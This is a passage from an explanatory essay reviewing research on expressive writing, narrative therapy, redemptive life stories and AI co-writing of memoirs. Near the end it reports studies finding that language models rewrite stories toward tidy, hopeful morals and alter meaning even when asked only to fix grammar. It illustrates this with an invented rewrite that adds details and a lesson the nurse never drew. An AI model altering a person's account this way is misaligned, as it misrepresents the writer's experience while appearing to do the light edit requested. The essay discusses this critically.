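Two later papers analyzed the same trial again, this time with 109 participants, and both had results more favorable to storytelling. In *Tell me a story*, Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017) examined how coherent people considered their own accounts of the separation. People who were less caught up in the separation reported more coherent accounts, and people with more coherent accounts had fewer symptoms of depression and less distress about the divorce seven and a half months later. The strength of this chain of associations varied with the writing task.

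This fits the original result better than it might seem to, because Sbarra's team assigned people to try to write a coherent story, while Bourassa and colleagues measured whether people felt they had one. People may feel that their divorce makes sense because they are already recovering, in which case giving them a coherent story earlier would have done little. Bourassa and colleagues prefer to see narrative as a plausible cause of recovery, but their data can't settle the question because they didn't assign coherence at random.

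The other paper, *Impact of Narrative Expressive Writing on Heart Rate*, is harder to dismiss because it does compare the randomly assigned groups. About eight months after the writing, people who had written the story of their marriage had lower heart rates than the others and more variation in the time between heartbeats, which is generally a sign of good health. Blue (2017), in *Narrative Journaling May Help Heart's Health Post-Divorce*, reports that this held at rest, during a stressful maths task and when the researchers reminded people of their divorce. Brooding made no difference to these results.

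If both results are right, three sessions of storytelling made some people who brood feel worse but calmed their hearts. This is possible because mood and physiology often diverge. But the results come from several analyses of many measures in one modest sample, which raises the odds that some of the differences are due to chance. The heart measures are also only markers of health, and nobody has shown that the storytellers went on to have less heart disease.

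### Brooders who benefited

Other trials found the opposite of Sbarra's. Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker (2006) had people write for 20 minutes on three consecutive days, the same amount as Sbarra's separated adults. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* (Yang and Li, 2020) reports that this writing reduced depression six months later by reducing brooding. In a later trial by Sloan and colleagues, also with three sessions, the people who brooded most were the least depressed two, four and six months after expressive writing.

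Timing may explain why the same exercise helped brooders in one trial and hurt them in another. Sbarra's participants were all in the middle of a separation, whereas people in ordinary expressive writing trials choose their own subject, and many pick something that ended years ago. The trials may also have singled out different people, because one measured the search for meaning in a particular loss, which is a temporary state, and the other measured brooding, which is a fairly stable habit. Or one of the results may be due to chance.

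Yang and Li ran a small trial with 19 students who often ruminated in harmful ways. Ten of them wrote once a week for five weeks, with instructions to look for good consequences of bad events and to relive happy ones, while the other nine waited. The writers' depression and negative rumination fell. A counsellor also read their texts, commented on them and discussed their daily homework, so the writing was only part of what they received. Some of the reported effects are implausibly large, at up to 4.4 standard deviations. Still, the trial suggests that a habitual ruminator can write about painful events without getting worse when someone guides them.

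### Writing while the trouble is still going on

A trial that began in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, gives some support to the idea that timing matters. In *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress*, Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe (2020) randomly assigned 120 Serbian speakers either to five 20-minute sessions of writing about their lives during the pandemic or to a control group that did not write. The day after the last session, the writers' average stress score had risen from 10.2 to 11.6. The control group's average had fallen from 8.3 to 7.2, but that change was not statistically significant.

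The writers mainly got worse on stress, and the effect was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation on the stress scale). They also did worse on overall distress after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, but depression, anxiety and well-being showed no significant difference. A month later the groups did not differ on any of these measures, and overall distress had fallen in both.

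The trial has some limitations. The writers were considerably more distressed than the control group before they began writing, averaging 22.0 against 15.8 on the combined scale. Only 74 people remained at the one-month follow-up. Because the control group didn't write, the trial can't show whether five sessions of writing on a neutral subject would have been any less stressful during a lockdown.

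Vukčević Marković and colleagues suspect that the writing turned into rumination because nobody could yet look back on the pandemic as a finished event or say when it would end. Sbarra has a similar worry about separations that are still unfolding. Even so, two-thirds of the writers said they had benefited personally. They answered a month later, when their stress had dropped below its starting level, and they couldn't have known that people who hadn't written were doing just as well.

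### Worst experiences and happy ones

In an experiment by Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof, people who wrote about their worst experience later felt better than people who only thought about it. This result helps balance the findings of the separation study. Valtonen treats the thinking task as close to rumination. People who think about a terrible memory for 15 minutes may keep returning to the same few thoughts, while people who write have to finish one sentence and start another. On this view, writing partly cures rumination, at least for people whose event is over and who do not brood while they write.

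The same psychologists found the opposite for happy memories. Students who thought about a happy experience were later more satisfied with their lives than students who wrote about one. In another experiment, students who wrote about their happiest moments, especially if they analysed them, ended up with lower well-being than students who replayed them. One explanation is that working out why something happened makes it feel more ordinary, which helps after a car crash but takes some of the pleasure out of remembering a wedding.

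Asking "why" about something good does not always spoil it. *Abstract “why” Thoughts About Success Lead to Greater Positive Generalization* found that athletes who thought about why they had succeeded drew broader positive conclusions. The two findings can both be true, because confidence before the next race is a different outcome from pleasure in an old memory. Still, a person who shows a chatbot a page about the best day of their life may not need help working out what it meant.

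### Who is at risk

Trials of this size are poor at finding moderators, which are characteristics that change the effect of a treatment. If half of Sbarra's 90 participants had been searching for meaning, spread evenly over the three tasks, each task would have had about 15 searchers. With two groups of 15, a difference has to reach roughly 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant, about six times the average effect of expressive writing in the 2023 meta-analysis. A small trial can therefore detect a moderator only when the observed difference is very large, and some differences that large are due to chance.

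The published findings on moderators also conflict. The pandemic trial found more harm among men and among people over 30, but the writing group included only about 11 men. In the meta-analysis by Reinhold and colleagues, expressive writing worked better in trials with more women, which fits the pandemic trial, and in trials with older participants, which does not. *My Sadness* cites research in which emotionally expressive people had a particularly large reduction in anxiety. Brooding is the characteristic with the best theory behind it, but one trial found harm among people who brood more and another found extra benefit. Sbarra's team had predicted the reverse of what it found, and explained the result afterwards.

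The evidence on how the content of people's writing affects them is somewhat better than the evidence on the role of personality, because researchers can randomly assign questions but not personalities. It gives some reason to think that people are more likely to get worse when they keep asking what is wrong with them than when they describe what happened or consider it as a sympathetic outsider would. The risk is probably higher if the event isn't over.

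On that basis, the woman in the spare room has more reason for caution than the retired nurse, whose first winter on the ward was decades ago. The woman is newly divorced and, if she is writing about lying awake, may well be going over the marriage at night already. A story with three pages on why her husband left would probably be riskier for her than one in which the character gets up and makes tea. This is uncertain, though, because the people in these trials wrote their own words, and she has asked a chatbot to write hers.

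## How do therapists help people retell their lives, and does it work?

Most people in the writing trials had nobody to help them with the story, whereas in narrative therapy that help is the therapist's main job. The family therapists Michael White, in Australia, and David Epston, in New Zealand, developed the method in the 1980s. In *Narrative Means to Therapeutic Ends*, first published in 1990, White and Epston (2024) assume that people have problems when their life stories leave out too much of what they have lived through. Many therapists now use the method, but the evidence for it is thin, and in a controlled trial with depressed adults it did worse than cognitive behavioural therapy on the main measure.

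### Separating the person from the problem

White developed this technique, which he called externalising, mostly with families who had brought a child to therapy. In 1984 he and one family began talking about a boy's soiling as the work of a character called Sneaky Poo. Practitioners often sum up the idea as "the person is not the problem, the problem is the problem". According to Findlay's *Naming problems as political action* (2016), the slogan does not appear in print in its usual wording, though White used very similar wording in 1987.

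*Narrative Therapy with Children and their Families* (White and Morgan, 2006) describes White's work with Richard, a seven-year-old who was afraid of many things, hardly slept and avoided school. White asked him to paint his fears, then remarked that nobody could get any sleep with fears like these running around. Richard said he hardly slept himself. White asked whether that was fair, and Richard said, "It's really not fair." When White wondered aloud whether the neighbours were getting any sleep, Richard decided to go home and ask them. Later he said that the fears needed "a good education" and should be locked up at night. White asked how, and Richard said he would tie them up in a box before bedtime and let them out in the morning to play.

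White divides this conversation into four stages. First, Richard described the problem in his own terms by painting and naming the fears. He and White then worked out how the fears affected his life. Next, Richard judged those effects. Finally, he explained why he objected to them, which meant saying what he wanted for himself. The therapist can build on this explanation, because a boy who is indignant about losing sleep and friends has already begun to describe a life not controlled by his fears.

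Three weeks later Richard was sleeping better and had gone back to school part-time. This is one success, reported by the therapist, and children's fears often fade anyway. But White's questions differed from the kind that seemed to harm people in the rumination experiments. He asked things Richard could answer, such as "what do the fears do at night?", and never asked what was wrong with him.

### Finding what the story leaves out

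The next step is re-authoring, which means building a preferred account of one's life from events that the problem-centred account leaves out. White called these events unique outcomes. *Using therapeutic documents* (Fox, 2003) describes Sue, a teenager who faced permanent exclusion from school because of her temper and had been cutting herself. But in the previous four weeks she had attended more often, and a teacher she usually clashed with had sent home letters praising her behaviour. She had also stayed away from the friends who got her into trouble, although this led to some bullying.

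A therapist who hears of such an event asks how the person managed it and what it suggests they want. Fox asked Sue whether she had been taking control of her life, and asked her mother what the changes might mean for Sue's hopes. The therapist can then ask about earlier events that fit, so that a good month becomes part of a longer history.

The events in a retold story have to be real. If Sue had not gone to school more often, a story about her taking control would have been flattery, and she would probably have known it. A chatbot given a single diary entry has only the events the writer chose to include, which may be the ones that support the gloomy version. Re-authoring requires it to ask about other events rather than invent them.

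### Telling it to witnesses

White also wanted other people to hear the new account. He took the idea from the anthropologist Barbara Myerhoff, who had studied a community of poor, elderly Jewish people in Los Angeles whom the wider community barely noticed. They held what Myerhoff called definitional ceremonies, occasions for being seen on their own terms.

White (1995), in *Reflecting Teamwork as Definitional Ceremony*, turns this into a four-part meeting. The therapist interviews the person while a small team listens. They then swap places, and the person listens while the team members talk to one another about what they heard. Next, the person says what they made of that conversation, and finally everyone discusses the session together.

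White had seen how badly open ward rounds could affect psychiatric patients, so he gave the team strict rules. They must not diagnose, advise or try to solve the person's problems. They show curiosity about developments the person is pleased with, and they explain how their own lives shaped their response. White also warned against praise, because it still puts the listener in the position of a judge. A chatbot could follow most of these rules, but it has no life of its own to draw on when explaining its response.

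Witnesses can also protect people who are not in the room. In work with men who had been abusive, White asked women and children for feedback on the men's plans to change, because the men and their therapist might repeat the old behaviour without noticing. If the man who fell out with his brother blames "the Grudge" for what he shouted, his brother may describe the argument differently.

### Who is steering?

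White described the therapist's position as "decentred and influential". In workshop notes from 2005, he explained that the client's stories and knowledge come first, while the therapist builds "a scaffold, through questions and reflections". The therapist influences the retelling by choosing what to ask about, while the client supplies its meaning.

Practitioners often remember only the "decentred" half of this. Semeschuk (2026), in *Towards a decentred, politically influential, accountable and yet uncertain narrative practice*, searched White's published writings and found "decentred" and "influential" together in two places, and "decentred" or its variants without "influential" more than 40 times.

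In *The Ethic of Collaboration and Decentred Practice*, a text from 1997, White (2020) worries mainly about therapy that revolves around the therapist's expertise. The therapist starts checking the work against a theory and pays less attention to what is happening in the client's life. White thought this was bad for therapists too, because they keep encountering their own ideas in the work and wear themselves out. His reasons are partly ethical, and those would still hold even if a more directive therapist got equally good results.

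The family therapist Salvador Minuchin doubted that the client was in charge. He said watching White was "like watching a sheep dog at work", and that White asked one question after another to push people towards the positive story he wanted for them. White replied that if people treat every use of a therapist's power as equal, they can't tell the more imposing uses from the less imposing ones, or improve on them.

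White's writing gives Minuchin some support. When a child talked about both "beating Mr Mischief" and "getting my life back from Mr Mischief", White would usually base his next questions on the second phrase, because he was wary of battle metaphors. He was using the child's words, but he chose which of them to develop into the story. Semeschuk, who studied recordings of White's sessions, concluded that he was mostly at the less imposing end of the range but was sometimes more imposing.

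Minuchin seems right that these questions steer people, and White seems right that the amount of steering matters. Richard could have told White that the fears were fair, but a seven-year-old was unlikely to say that to a kindly adult. A finished page makes it even harder to disagree, because a person has to notice the interpretation before they can reject it. But none of the outcome studies below compared narrative therapists who steered more with those who steered less, so the case for White's stance rests on ethics and clinical experience.

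### When the therapist does the writing

Narrative therapists also write letters to their clients, which is the closest human precedent for an AI that turns someone's spoken memories into prose. Epston wrote them because he thought people forget the words of a good conversation within a few blocks of the therapist's office, whereas a letter lasts.

Fox reproduces a short letter to Haley, a girl whose schoolmates had set her hair on fire and hit her with a brick. He repeats what she had told him, including that she had enjoyed three months at a different school and concluded that her present school was the problem. He also praises her, saying that she seems kind, friendly and able, and ends by asking what difference it would make to her life to remember that there was nothing wrong with her. Haley said it was the nicest letter she had ever received.

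Fox passes on advice to quote the person's exact words, put interpretations as questions, and use "might" and "maybe", which would suit a chatbot too. But a therapist's letter addresses the client as "you" and carries the therapist's signature, so the client can see whose interpretation it is. A memoir chapter written by an AI says "I", so even if the AI follows all of this advice, its interpretations can look like the person's own.

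One of Fox's documents comes closer to ghostwriting. Anita, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, often felt overwhelmed by the belief that she was a bad parent. She and Fox both signed a certificate, made up entirely of her words, which declared that she had always done her best to bring up her children lovingly. Fox had it laminated at credit-card size, and she told him that it helped her resist the critical voices she heard. Fox had not been there when the children were growing up. That may hardly matter for a card in her handbag, but it would matter more in a memoir her children were going to read.

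White and Epston asked clients how many sessions a letter from their therapist was worth, and the average answer was 4.5. In a small study by other therapists, the average was 3.2 sessions, and clients credited letters with 52.8% of the benefit of therapy. Fox finds these results hard to dispute, but the question implies that a letter is worth some number of sessions, and clients may overrate a letter from a therapist they like. A better test would compare therapy with and without letters.

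Letters can also fail completely. Without asking first, Fox wrote one to a ten-year-old boy who was not eating enough, and the boy put it in the bin unopened.

### What the outcome studies found

The most impressive result comes from *Effectiveness of narrative therapy for depressive symptoms in adults with somatic disorders* (2024), a meta-analysis of studies with 4,879 physically ill participants. Narrative therapy reduced their depressive symptoms by 1.64 standard deviations relative to comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had the therapy ended up less depressed than about 95% of those who did not.

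That effect is hard to believe because it is about twice that of psychotherapy for PTSD compared with a waiting list (0.78), and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. Most of the studies were Chinese, and only two examined patients with depression, so the result is weak evidence about people who seek help because they are depressed. The reviewers report that their result held up in sensitivity analyses, but these can't remove a bias that most of the studies share.

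A systematic review from December 2025 covers 36 studies of narrative treatments for adults with mental disorders. Symptoms of trauma, depression, anxiety and self-stigma fell consistently, with small to large effects. However, at most nine of the studies tested White and Epston's method, since 14 tested narrative exposure therapy, eight tested reminiscence therapies and five tested a programme that combines storytelling with cognitive therapy. The reviewers also noticed that participants valued changes in how they saw themselves, which researchers seldom measured.

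Narrative exposure therapy has the stronger trial evidence, particularly for PTSD in refugees and survivors of war, but its method is different. The patient recounts their whole life in order, slowing down at the traumatic events to describe what they saw, felt and thought until the fear begins to subside. The therapist writes the account down and reads it back at the next session for the patient to correct. This is another precedent for AI drafting, but the aim is a complete and orderly record that includes the worst parts, not a preferred version of the story. Because the aims differ, success with this treatment doesn't show that Richard's box works.

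The most informative study here of White and Epston's method is Lopes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2014), *Narrative Therapy vs. Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for moderate depression*. A clinic secretary in northern Portugal assigned depressed adults alternately, in order of arrival, to up to 20 sessions of either narrative therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to question gloomy interpretations and test them against events.

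| | Narrative therapy (34 people) | CBT (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average depression score before | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| Average depression score after | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Improvement in depression, everyone who started (*d*) | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Improvement in depression, those who finished (*d*) | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Improvement in general distress, everyone who started (*d*) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Dropped out | 14 | 9 |

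These effect sizes measure change from people's own earlier scores, not differences from a control group, so they are not comparable with the 1.64 above or the 0.12 for expressive writing.

Among everyone who started treatment, CBT reduced depression significantly more than narrative therapy did (*p* = .046). The difference was not significant among those who finished, but that comparison leaves out 14 of the 34 people in narrative therapy, who may have left because it wasn't helping. The CBT patients started out somewhat more depressed, which gave them more room to improve, although the analysis adjusted for this. More of them also saw novice therapists, which, if it had any effect, should have made CBT look less effective.

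Lopes and colleagues suggest that CBT got people doing things again in the first sessions, while narrative therapy began with their stories. Some depressed people may not be able to concentrate well enough for that at first. This is a guess, but it is relevant to anyone who opens a chatbot on a very bad day and starts rewriting their life. An earlier study by Vromans and Schweitzer reported a larger improvement (1.10) after only eight sessions of narrative therapy, but it had no comparison group. Lopes and colleagues concluded that narrative therapy needs more trials before anyone can recommend it for depression.

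### Innovative moments

A depression questionnaire might miss some of what narrative therapy changes. Miguel Gonçalves, one of Lopes's co-authors, has developed a measure based on what clients say in therapy. Coders search session transcripts for "innovative moments", in which the client describes a thought, feeling or action that breaks with the problem story. The remarks in the table are invented for the man who fell out with his brother.

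| Type | Getting some distance from the problem | Centred on change |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I drove to his street on Sunday, though I didn't knock." | "I'm going to ring my cousin as well. I've been avoiding her too." |
| Reflection | "This row has decided what I do every weekend." | "I used to rehearse the argument all night. Now I catch myself and stop." |
| Protest | "I'm sick of Dad's money deciding whether we speak." | "I'm allowed to want a brother." |

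Clients who do well in therapy tend to shift from remarks like those in the middle column to remarks like those in the right column. But a client who is already recovering will have more new things to report, so the remarks may be a sign of recovery without helping to cause it.

### A simulated narrative therapist

*Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents INT, a chatbot that imitates a narrative therapist. Before each reply, a language model (GPT-4o) identifies which of four stages the conversation has reached: building trust, externalising the problem, re-authoring, or reconnecting the person with important relationships. It then selects how deeply to probe, retrieves five similar replies by expert therapists and writes its own in their style.

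The researchers first tested INT on 260 simulated clients, based on profiles of real people who had sought emotional support. GPT-4o played the therapist, the clients and the supervisor who scored the sessions. Even so, four ordinary chatbots given only written instructions produced more innovative moments overall than INT did, though INT led on the more advanced kinds. Feng and colleagues suspect that the simulated clients were too compliant. Clients who accept every reframing would have breakthroughs with almost any therapist, so the test could not reliably separate INT from the other chatbots.

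They also recruited 200 people, mostly students, who each talked to one of ten systems about a personal problem for at least half an hour. On a five-point scale, INT averaged 3.25 and the best ordinary chatbot 2.72. INT was no better at reassuring people. Its advantage came from externalising, re-authoring and reconnecting, which its designers had built it to do. Trained coders read ten sessions per system. Innovative moments made up 29.7% of the words in INT's sessions, compared with 21.9% for the best ordinary chatbot, and INT drew out nearly twice as much of the advanced kind.

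Part of that gap may come from the arithmetic. The published formula is:

*salience = client's words in innovative moments ÷ all words by client and therapist*

A talkative therapist therefore lowers the score even if the client says the same things. In a follow-up with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and its users' messages 39, while plain GPT-4o's replies averaged 113 words and its users' messages 32. If users spent half their words on innovative moments in both cases, INT would score about 18% and GPT-4o 11%. INT could thus score higher just by letting users do more of the talking, which may well be an improvement but doesn't show that it changed what they said.

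Researchers can use simulated clients to check whether a chatbot follows a method and to catch bad replies before a distressed person sees them. Simulated clients can't show whether the method helps, because they have no life between sessions in which to try out the new story. Real participants give better evidence about how people respond in conversation, but half an hour is too short to distinguish a lasting change from politeness or a good mood. Feng and colleagues did not measure depression or follow up with participants, and they say longer studies must establish whether innovative moments improve well-being. Such a study would need a control group that spent the same time with an ordinary chatbot, and would have to count the people who stopped logging in.

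## Is a more hopeful version of a story better for the person?

Narrative therapists help people build an account of their lives that they prefer, usually a more hopeful one. People whose life stories turn bad events into good ones tend to be happier, and in experiments, people who briefly retold their lives as a heroic journey felt slightly better right afterwards. But the best evidence on whether the better story or the better mood comes first is about stories in which people shape their own lives. Those stories don't have to end well, whereas language models tend to write happy endings.

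### From bad to good, and from good to bad

A redemption sequence, as McAdams calls it, is a passage of a life story in which something bad leads to something good. In a contamination sequence, something good turns bad, and the ending spoils what came before. The table illustrates these and two other ways of telling a hard experience, using sentences invented for a woman whose bakery failed.

| Way of telling it | What she might write |
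|---|---|
| Redemption | "I lost the bakery, and that's how I finally got to know my sons." |
| Contamination | "The second shop was our dream, and it finished the marriage." |
| Agency | "I lost the bakery. I told the staff myself and paid the flour man first." |
| Recuperation | "I lost the bakery. I still avoid that street, but I sleep now." |

Redemption, where a story turns from bad to good, is usually associated with higher well-being, and contamination, where it turns from good to bad, with lower well-being, according to *Motivational and Affective Themes in the Life Stories of Underserved Emerging Adults* (Dunlop, Lind and colleagues, 2022). In a 2001 study by McAdams and colleagues, redemption predicted students' well-being better than the overall cheerfulness of their stories did, so the turn itself seems to matter separately from the general mood.

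Redemption in people's life stories is moderately linked to flourishing. McAdams's team interviewed people in their mid-fifties around Chicago for two to three hours each, and coders checked 12 parts of every interview for redemption. Rogers and colleagues (2023) later analysed 60 of these interviews. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.35, so redemption accounts for roughly 12% of the differences in flourishing between people.

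Even that may slightly overstate the link between redemption and flourishing, because the flourishing score included generativity, or commitment to the well-being of future generations. McAdams developed his ideas about redemption by studying highly generative Americans, as he recounts in his intellectual autobiography, *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*.

A correlation also doesn't show that writing a more hopeful story makes people feel better. The baker may write about her sons because she already feels better, and in a worse month she might have written about the debts. Or she may really have got to know her sons, which cheered her up and gave her story a better ending. In that case, a woman whose sons have stopped ringing would gain nothing by writing the same sentence.

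### What changed first during therapy

In *Living into the story* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Adler examined the order in which people's personal narratives and mental health changed during psychotherapy. He had 47 adults write a narrative and fill in a mental health questionnaire before they started therapy and again after every session, for 12 assessments in all. Coders then scored the nearly 600 narratives for coherence and for agency, the sense that a person can influence the course of their own life.

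Agency in the stories rose over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. People whose agency rose more also improved more in mental health. Adler then tested which change came first and found that agency rose before mental health improved.

This counts against the idea that people tell better stories only because they already feel better, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A patient who stands up to her boss on Monday might write a more agentic story that week and score better on the questionnaire the week after, even if the story contributed nothing to the improvement. Adler also had no comparison group outside therapy.

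Timberlake and Fesel (2023), in *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment*, raise further doubts. Adler's participants wrote their own assessments of their sessions, so the texts may give a filtered view of what happened, and the writing itself may have helped. Other studies did find that stories became more coherent during therapy, but they mostly used accounts of the past, whereas Adler's participants wrote about the present.

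Longer studies also link agency to well-being. In one, 157 adults in late midlife wrote once a year for nine years about their greatest challenge. Agency and communion (closeness to other people) in these accounts were both associated with higher well-being and less depression, even after the researchers controlled for personality traits.

Agency is different from hope. The baker's story shows agency because she told her staff herself, but it has no silver lining. An AI could make the story sound more agentic by changing "the bank closed us down" to "I decided it was time to close", but that would be false if the bank closed the shop. Nothing in Adler's study suggests that the baker would benefit from a false version.

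A story can become bleaker while therapy is working. Timberlake and Fesel followed a 28-year-old woman with avoidant personality disorder, which involves severe shyness and a fear of rejection, through 24 sessions. Her life story gained agency and coherence, but during therapy she described her need for closeness as less and less fulfilled. Six months after therapy ended, that theme had recovered. Timberlake and Fesel think she had come to see how little her relationships were giving her. This is only one case, but a co-writer who made her story more hopeful halfway through might have hidden what she was starting to notice.

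### Telling one's life as a hero's journey

Rogers and colleagues tested whether a hopeful story causes well-being. They randomly assigned people to retell their lives as a hero's journey, the plot Joseph Campbell described in 1949, in which someone leaves home, struggles and returns changed. *The House with a Million Windows* starts from their method.

American participants answered a series of online prompts in a sentence or two each. The prompts asked who they were, what change had started their journey, what they were striving for, what stood in their way, who helped, how they grew and what legacy they had left. A final prompt asked how they might see themselves "as a hero on an epic journey". The control group described neutral parts of their lives, such as two noticeable items in their house. The participants wrote their own answers, so the prompts served as scaffolding.

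| What the researchers measured | People | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| How much a newly written life story resembled a hero's journey, rated by coders | 240 | *d* = 0.29 |
| How meaningful life felt "right now" | 381 | *d* = 0.22 |
| Sense of flourishing | 381 | *d* = 0.26 |
| Seeing a current personal problem more positively | 267 | *d* = 0.26 |
| Coping with that problem, by their own account | 267 | *d* = 0.41 |
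| Coping shown in their written plans, rated by coders | 267 | No significant difference |

These effects are mostly small, but respectable for a fifteen-minute exercise. However, Rogers and colleagues measured them right after the exercise and don't know how long they last. People who have just described themselves as heroes may also feel they should sound like heroes on the next questionnaire. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this, since participants said they were coping better but coders rated their plans about the same.

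A larger study, with 449 people, tested which part of the exercise mattered. Ratings of meaning in life averaged 5.73 for the full exercise and 5.20 for the control task. They averaged 5.49 for people who wrote eight episodes of themselves as an "epic hero", and 5.46 for people who answered the seven questions in random order with no mention of heroes. Both parts seemed to contribute, but the full exercise did not do significantly better than either part alone. People may not need the hero plot to benefit, and the study did not compare that plot with a tragedy or a romance.

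In another experiment, 275 people did a task unrelated to life stories after the exercise. They looked at 30 strings of letters, such as XMXRTVTM, and picked the ones they thought followed a hidden pattern. Half of the strings did. After telling a heroic story, the restorying group saw more meaning in the strings, picking 12.3 on average compared with the control group's 11.1, but it was no more accurate. The published averages imply that about 45% of the extra strings were wrong, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

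Rogers and colleagues reply that real events rarely have a "true" meaning, and that people cope better when they can find meaning in whatever happens. This is reasonable when the baker decides what losing the shop has meant to her. It is less convincing when a person decides that their father's silence in the car was a goodbye, because that depends on what the father meant.

### The pressure to find a silver lining

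Some psychologists worry that Americans expect a redemptive ending whether or not the teller has one to give. McLean, Delker and colleagues (2020), in *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S.*, asked 1,872 adults to rate first-person accounts of six traumatic events, written with different endings. The raters preferred the redemptive versions and thought the people who told them were more likeable and had better personalities. McLean and colleagues write of the "compulsory nature of storying trauma". A person who admits they are still suffering may lose some sympathy, so they have a reason to add a lesson.

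The data don't support the word "compulsory." The raters were mostly university students judging strangers in invented accounts. The experiment shows what audiences like, but it would take evidence from survivors to show that they feel forced to supply it.

*Who has to tell their trauma story* (Delker, Salton and colleagues, 2020) reports that a redemptive ending made accounts of events such as a hurricane or a car accident seem to the same raters easier to tell and more likely to be told. It also made the raters feel that survivors had more of an obligation to tell them. A redemptive ending had none of these effects on accounts of sexual assault or childhood sexual abuse, and raters liked those narrators less than other narrators even when the ending was redemptive. So a survivor of sexual assault who agrees to an uplifting last paragraph may end up with a less accurate story and still be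 liked less than survivors of other events.

Redemptive stories aren't linked to better health for everyone either. Dunlop and colleagues cite research on adult children of alcoholics in which those who told more redemptive stories had worse emotional functioning. Perhaps some of them were saying "it made me strong" about something that was still hurting them. But among members of Alcoholics Anonymous, redemptive stories were linked to recovery, and in a study that included people diagnosed with a major illness, they predicted better health later. These two results are the best reply to the critics because they come from people with serious troubles. Together, the findings suggest that the same ending can suit one person and not another.

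McAdams accepts that redemption has limits. "How can you make a positive out of Katrina or the Holocaust?" he asks in a Newswise article. He still thinks people can add meaning and purpose to their lives by borrowing from the stories of highly generative adults.

People in other countries may not want this kind of ending. Ariana Turner and colleagues compared stories of adversity from the United States, Japan, Israel and Denmark, and found that both the themes and their links to well-being differed by culture (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Study explores how culture shapes the stories we tell about adversity*). Blackie and colleagues argued in 2020 that the standard British story of trauma may be one of recuperation, in which symptoms slowly ease and the person learns to live with the scars. The baker who still avoids the street but now sleeps has told that kind of story, which is hopeful without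 requiring the loss to have been good for her.

### A life without a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson makes a more basic objection. He rejects both the psychological claim that human beings naturally experience their lives as a story and the ethical claim that they ought to, because a good life requires it. People tend to conflate these two claims.

Strawson's main evidence is that people differ. Some, whom he calls Diachronic, feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, while those he calls Episodic don't. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He knows that he has a past and remembers parts of it, but he has little sense that it happened to the self he is now, and no wish to turn it into a story. He thinks Episodic people can be loyal, responsible and happy. He also thinks that storytelling can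 damage self-knowledge, since people alter the facts a little each time they retell them.

Defenders of narrative answer that Strawson defines it too narrowly. The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that a person's narrative can be largely implicit. People don't have to compose an autobiography, but they should be able to explain their actions in terms of their past and their plans when asked. On this view, a man who keeps a promise he made ten years ago already has a sense of his own story. Strawson anticipated this kind of reply and argued that if planning ahead is enough to count, then making a cup of coffee is a narrative too, and the claim that people need narratives becomes trivial.

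The correlation of 0.35 in the psychological evidence is compatible with a large minority of people who tell no redemptive stories and are perfectly content, so it doesn't show that those people ought to start. Strawson relies heavily on introspection and on writers he considers Episodic, such as Montaigne. This evidence shows that Episodic people exist but not how many there are.

Even if Strawson is wrong about most people, his view still matters in practice for someone using an AI, because a diary of unconnected days may be complete as it stands. A chatbot's offer to find a theme that connects the days presupposes that there is one.

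### Which way models push

By default, language models write tidy stories with a stated moral. *The House with a Million Windows* cites *StoryScope* (Russell and colleagues, 2026), which compared human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same prompts. The models' stories tended to have neat, linear plots and to explain their themes, while the human stories were more morally ambiguous and moved around more in time. These differences in plot and theme were enough to tell most of the machine stories from the human ones, without considering word choice.

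Stories written by language models also tend to be cheerful. Tian and colleagues compared the shape and emotional course of human and machine stories and found that the machine stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension (*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, 2024). The models they tested are now several generations old, so the finding may overstate this tendency in current models.

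These studies did not test why. One plausible cause is that developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. If the judges resemble the adults in the experiment by McLean and colleagues, they will prefer the redemptive version, and a model will learn to write it. Product design can also contribute. *The House with a Million Windows* notes that several AI journaling systems deliberately steer people towards positive themes, whereas literary fiction often stays focused on what is wrong.

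A model can also make different people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied 118 people in India and the United States who wrote short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with AI suggestions as they typed. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans and included less detail particular to their own lives. If the taste for redemption is partly American, AI suggestions might move a British or Japanese memoirist towards it in the same way, though the experiment didn't look at endings.

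Asking for a light edit may not prevent these changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai and colleagues gave models essays that people had written before chatbots were available. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models significantly changed the meaning. These were opinion essays, and it is unknown how often the same thing happens to memoirs.

In a memoir the change can be hard to see. Suppose the retired nurse dictates these three sentences:

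> The boy in bed six died on a Tuesday. I stripped the bed and Sister sent me to lunch. It was rhubarb crumble.

She asks an AI to make the passage flow. This rewrite is invented too, but it has the habits that the studies describe:

> The boy in bed six died on a Tuesday. I stripped the bed with trembling hands, and Sister quietly sent me to lunch. That day I learned that you must let someone care for you before you can care for others.

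The rewrite adds trembling hands and makes the ward sister kind, when she may only have been keeping to the lunch rota. It also replaces the crumble, the one detail that only the nurse could have supplied, with a lesson she never drew. She might have remembered the crumble for fifty years because eating it seemed monstrous, or because she was nineteen and hungry. The rewrite reads well and is rather moving, so she could easily approve it, and her grandchildren would then learn a lesson from her first winter on the ward that she hadn't drawn from it herself.

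## Does it matter whether the person or the AI writes the words?

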